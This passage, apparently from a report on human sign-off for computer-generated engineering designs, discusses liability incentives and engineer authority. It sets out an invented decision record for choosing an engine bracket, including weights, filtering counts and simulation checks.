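Having an engineer approve the design and take responsibility for it works only if the engineer is free to refuse. North Carolina's board expects the engineer to have the authority to change, reject or approve work in progress, and that is a practical test. If the engineer can't change the weights, order a simulation or delay production, the manager who can do those things should sign. The toolmaker could also state in writing which kinds of design its surrogate model predicts reliably, since an engineer can't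 easily find that out alone.

Liability also encourages some checks much more than others. The engineer answers for the bracket that the company builds, and almost never for a better one that it rejected. An engineer who would share the blame for a €500,000 recall but none of the credit for a €150,000 saving has good reason to reject an odd-looking bracket untested, even when a test would be worth the money to the company. Paying for such tests from a separate budget would remove part of that pressure. The institute's interviews recorded what lawyers and insurers believe about liability, so they can't establish whether engineers who face it find more faults.

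### A decision record for the brackets

A one-page record, filled in as the work proceeds, shows what the engineer controlled. In this invented example, a search produced 1,000 designs, of which brackets A to D remain.

| Entry | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|
| Limits | At most 0.90 kg (a first guess) and 1.00 mm of bending (the customer's requirement) |
| Objectives and weights | Minimize mass and bending. Accept up to 120 g of extra mass for each 0.1 mm less bending (decided before the search). Over the range from A to D, this equals a weight of 0.43 on mass. |
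| Designs generated | 1,000, with inputs, software version and all scores on file |
| Designs filtered out | 37 with no valid simulation result, 611 over a limit, 348 dominated |
| Checks on the shortlist | Bending in detailed simulation: A 0.93 mm, B 0.62 mm, C 0.46 mm, D 0.36 mm. C also passed a fatigue test while bolted to the engine. |
| Checks on rejected designs | Detailed simulation of 20 chosen at random. None served the written goals better than C. |
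| Tool's suggestion | B, at the tool's default of equal weights |
| Choice | C, both before and after seeing the suggestion |
| Reason | C weighs 150 g more than B and bends 0.16 mm less, which is 94 g for each 0.1 mm |
| Rejected alternatives | A: B bends 0.31 mm less for only 100 g more. B: C's extra stiffness is worth its mass at the agreed rate. D: costs another 250 g for 0.1 mm. |
| Not examined | 976 designs |
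| Approval | C meets its requirements. No claim that it is the best of the 1,000. Signed by the engineer, who had authority to change the inputs and order more checks. |

The record shows why the engineer overrode the tool. With equal weights, a tenth of a millimetre of deflection is worth 91 g, but the engineer had decided on 120 g before seeing any designs. The detailed simulations also mattered because, if each of the surrogate's deflection figures had a random error of 5%, there was about a one in four chance that moving from B to C really added more than 120 g for each tenth of a millimetre of deflection it removed. With errors of 1% in the detailed simulation, that chance is negligible.

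The random sample supports a much weaker claim, because finding nothing better among 20 rejected designs still leaves room for about 130 better ones among the 959 with valid simulation results. The engineer can still sign, because the case for C's safety rests on tests of C. The same page shows that B would be the right choice at 80 g for each tenth of a millimetre, so a colleague who would accept no more than that can raise it with whoever decided on 120 g.
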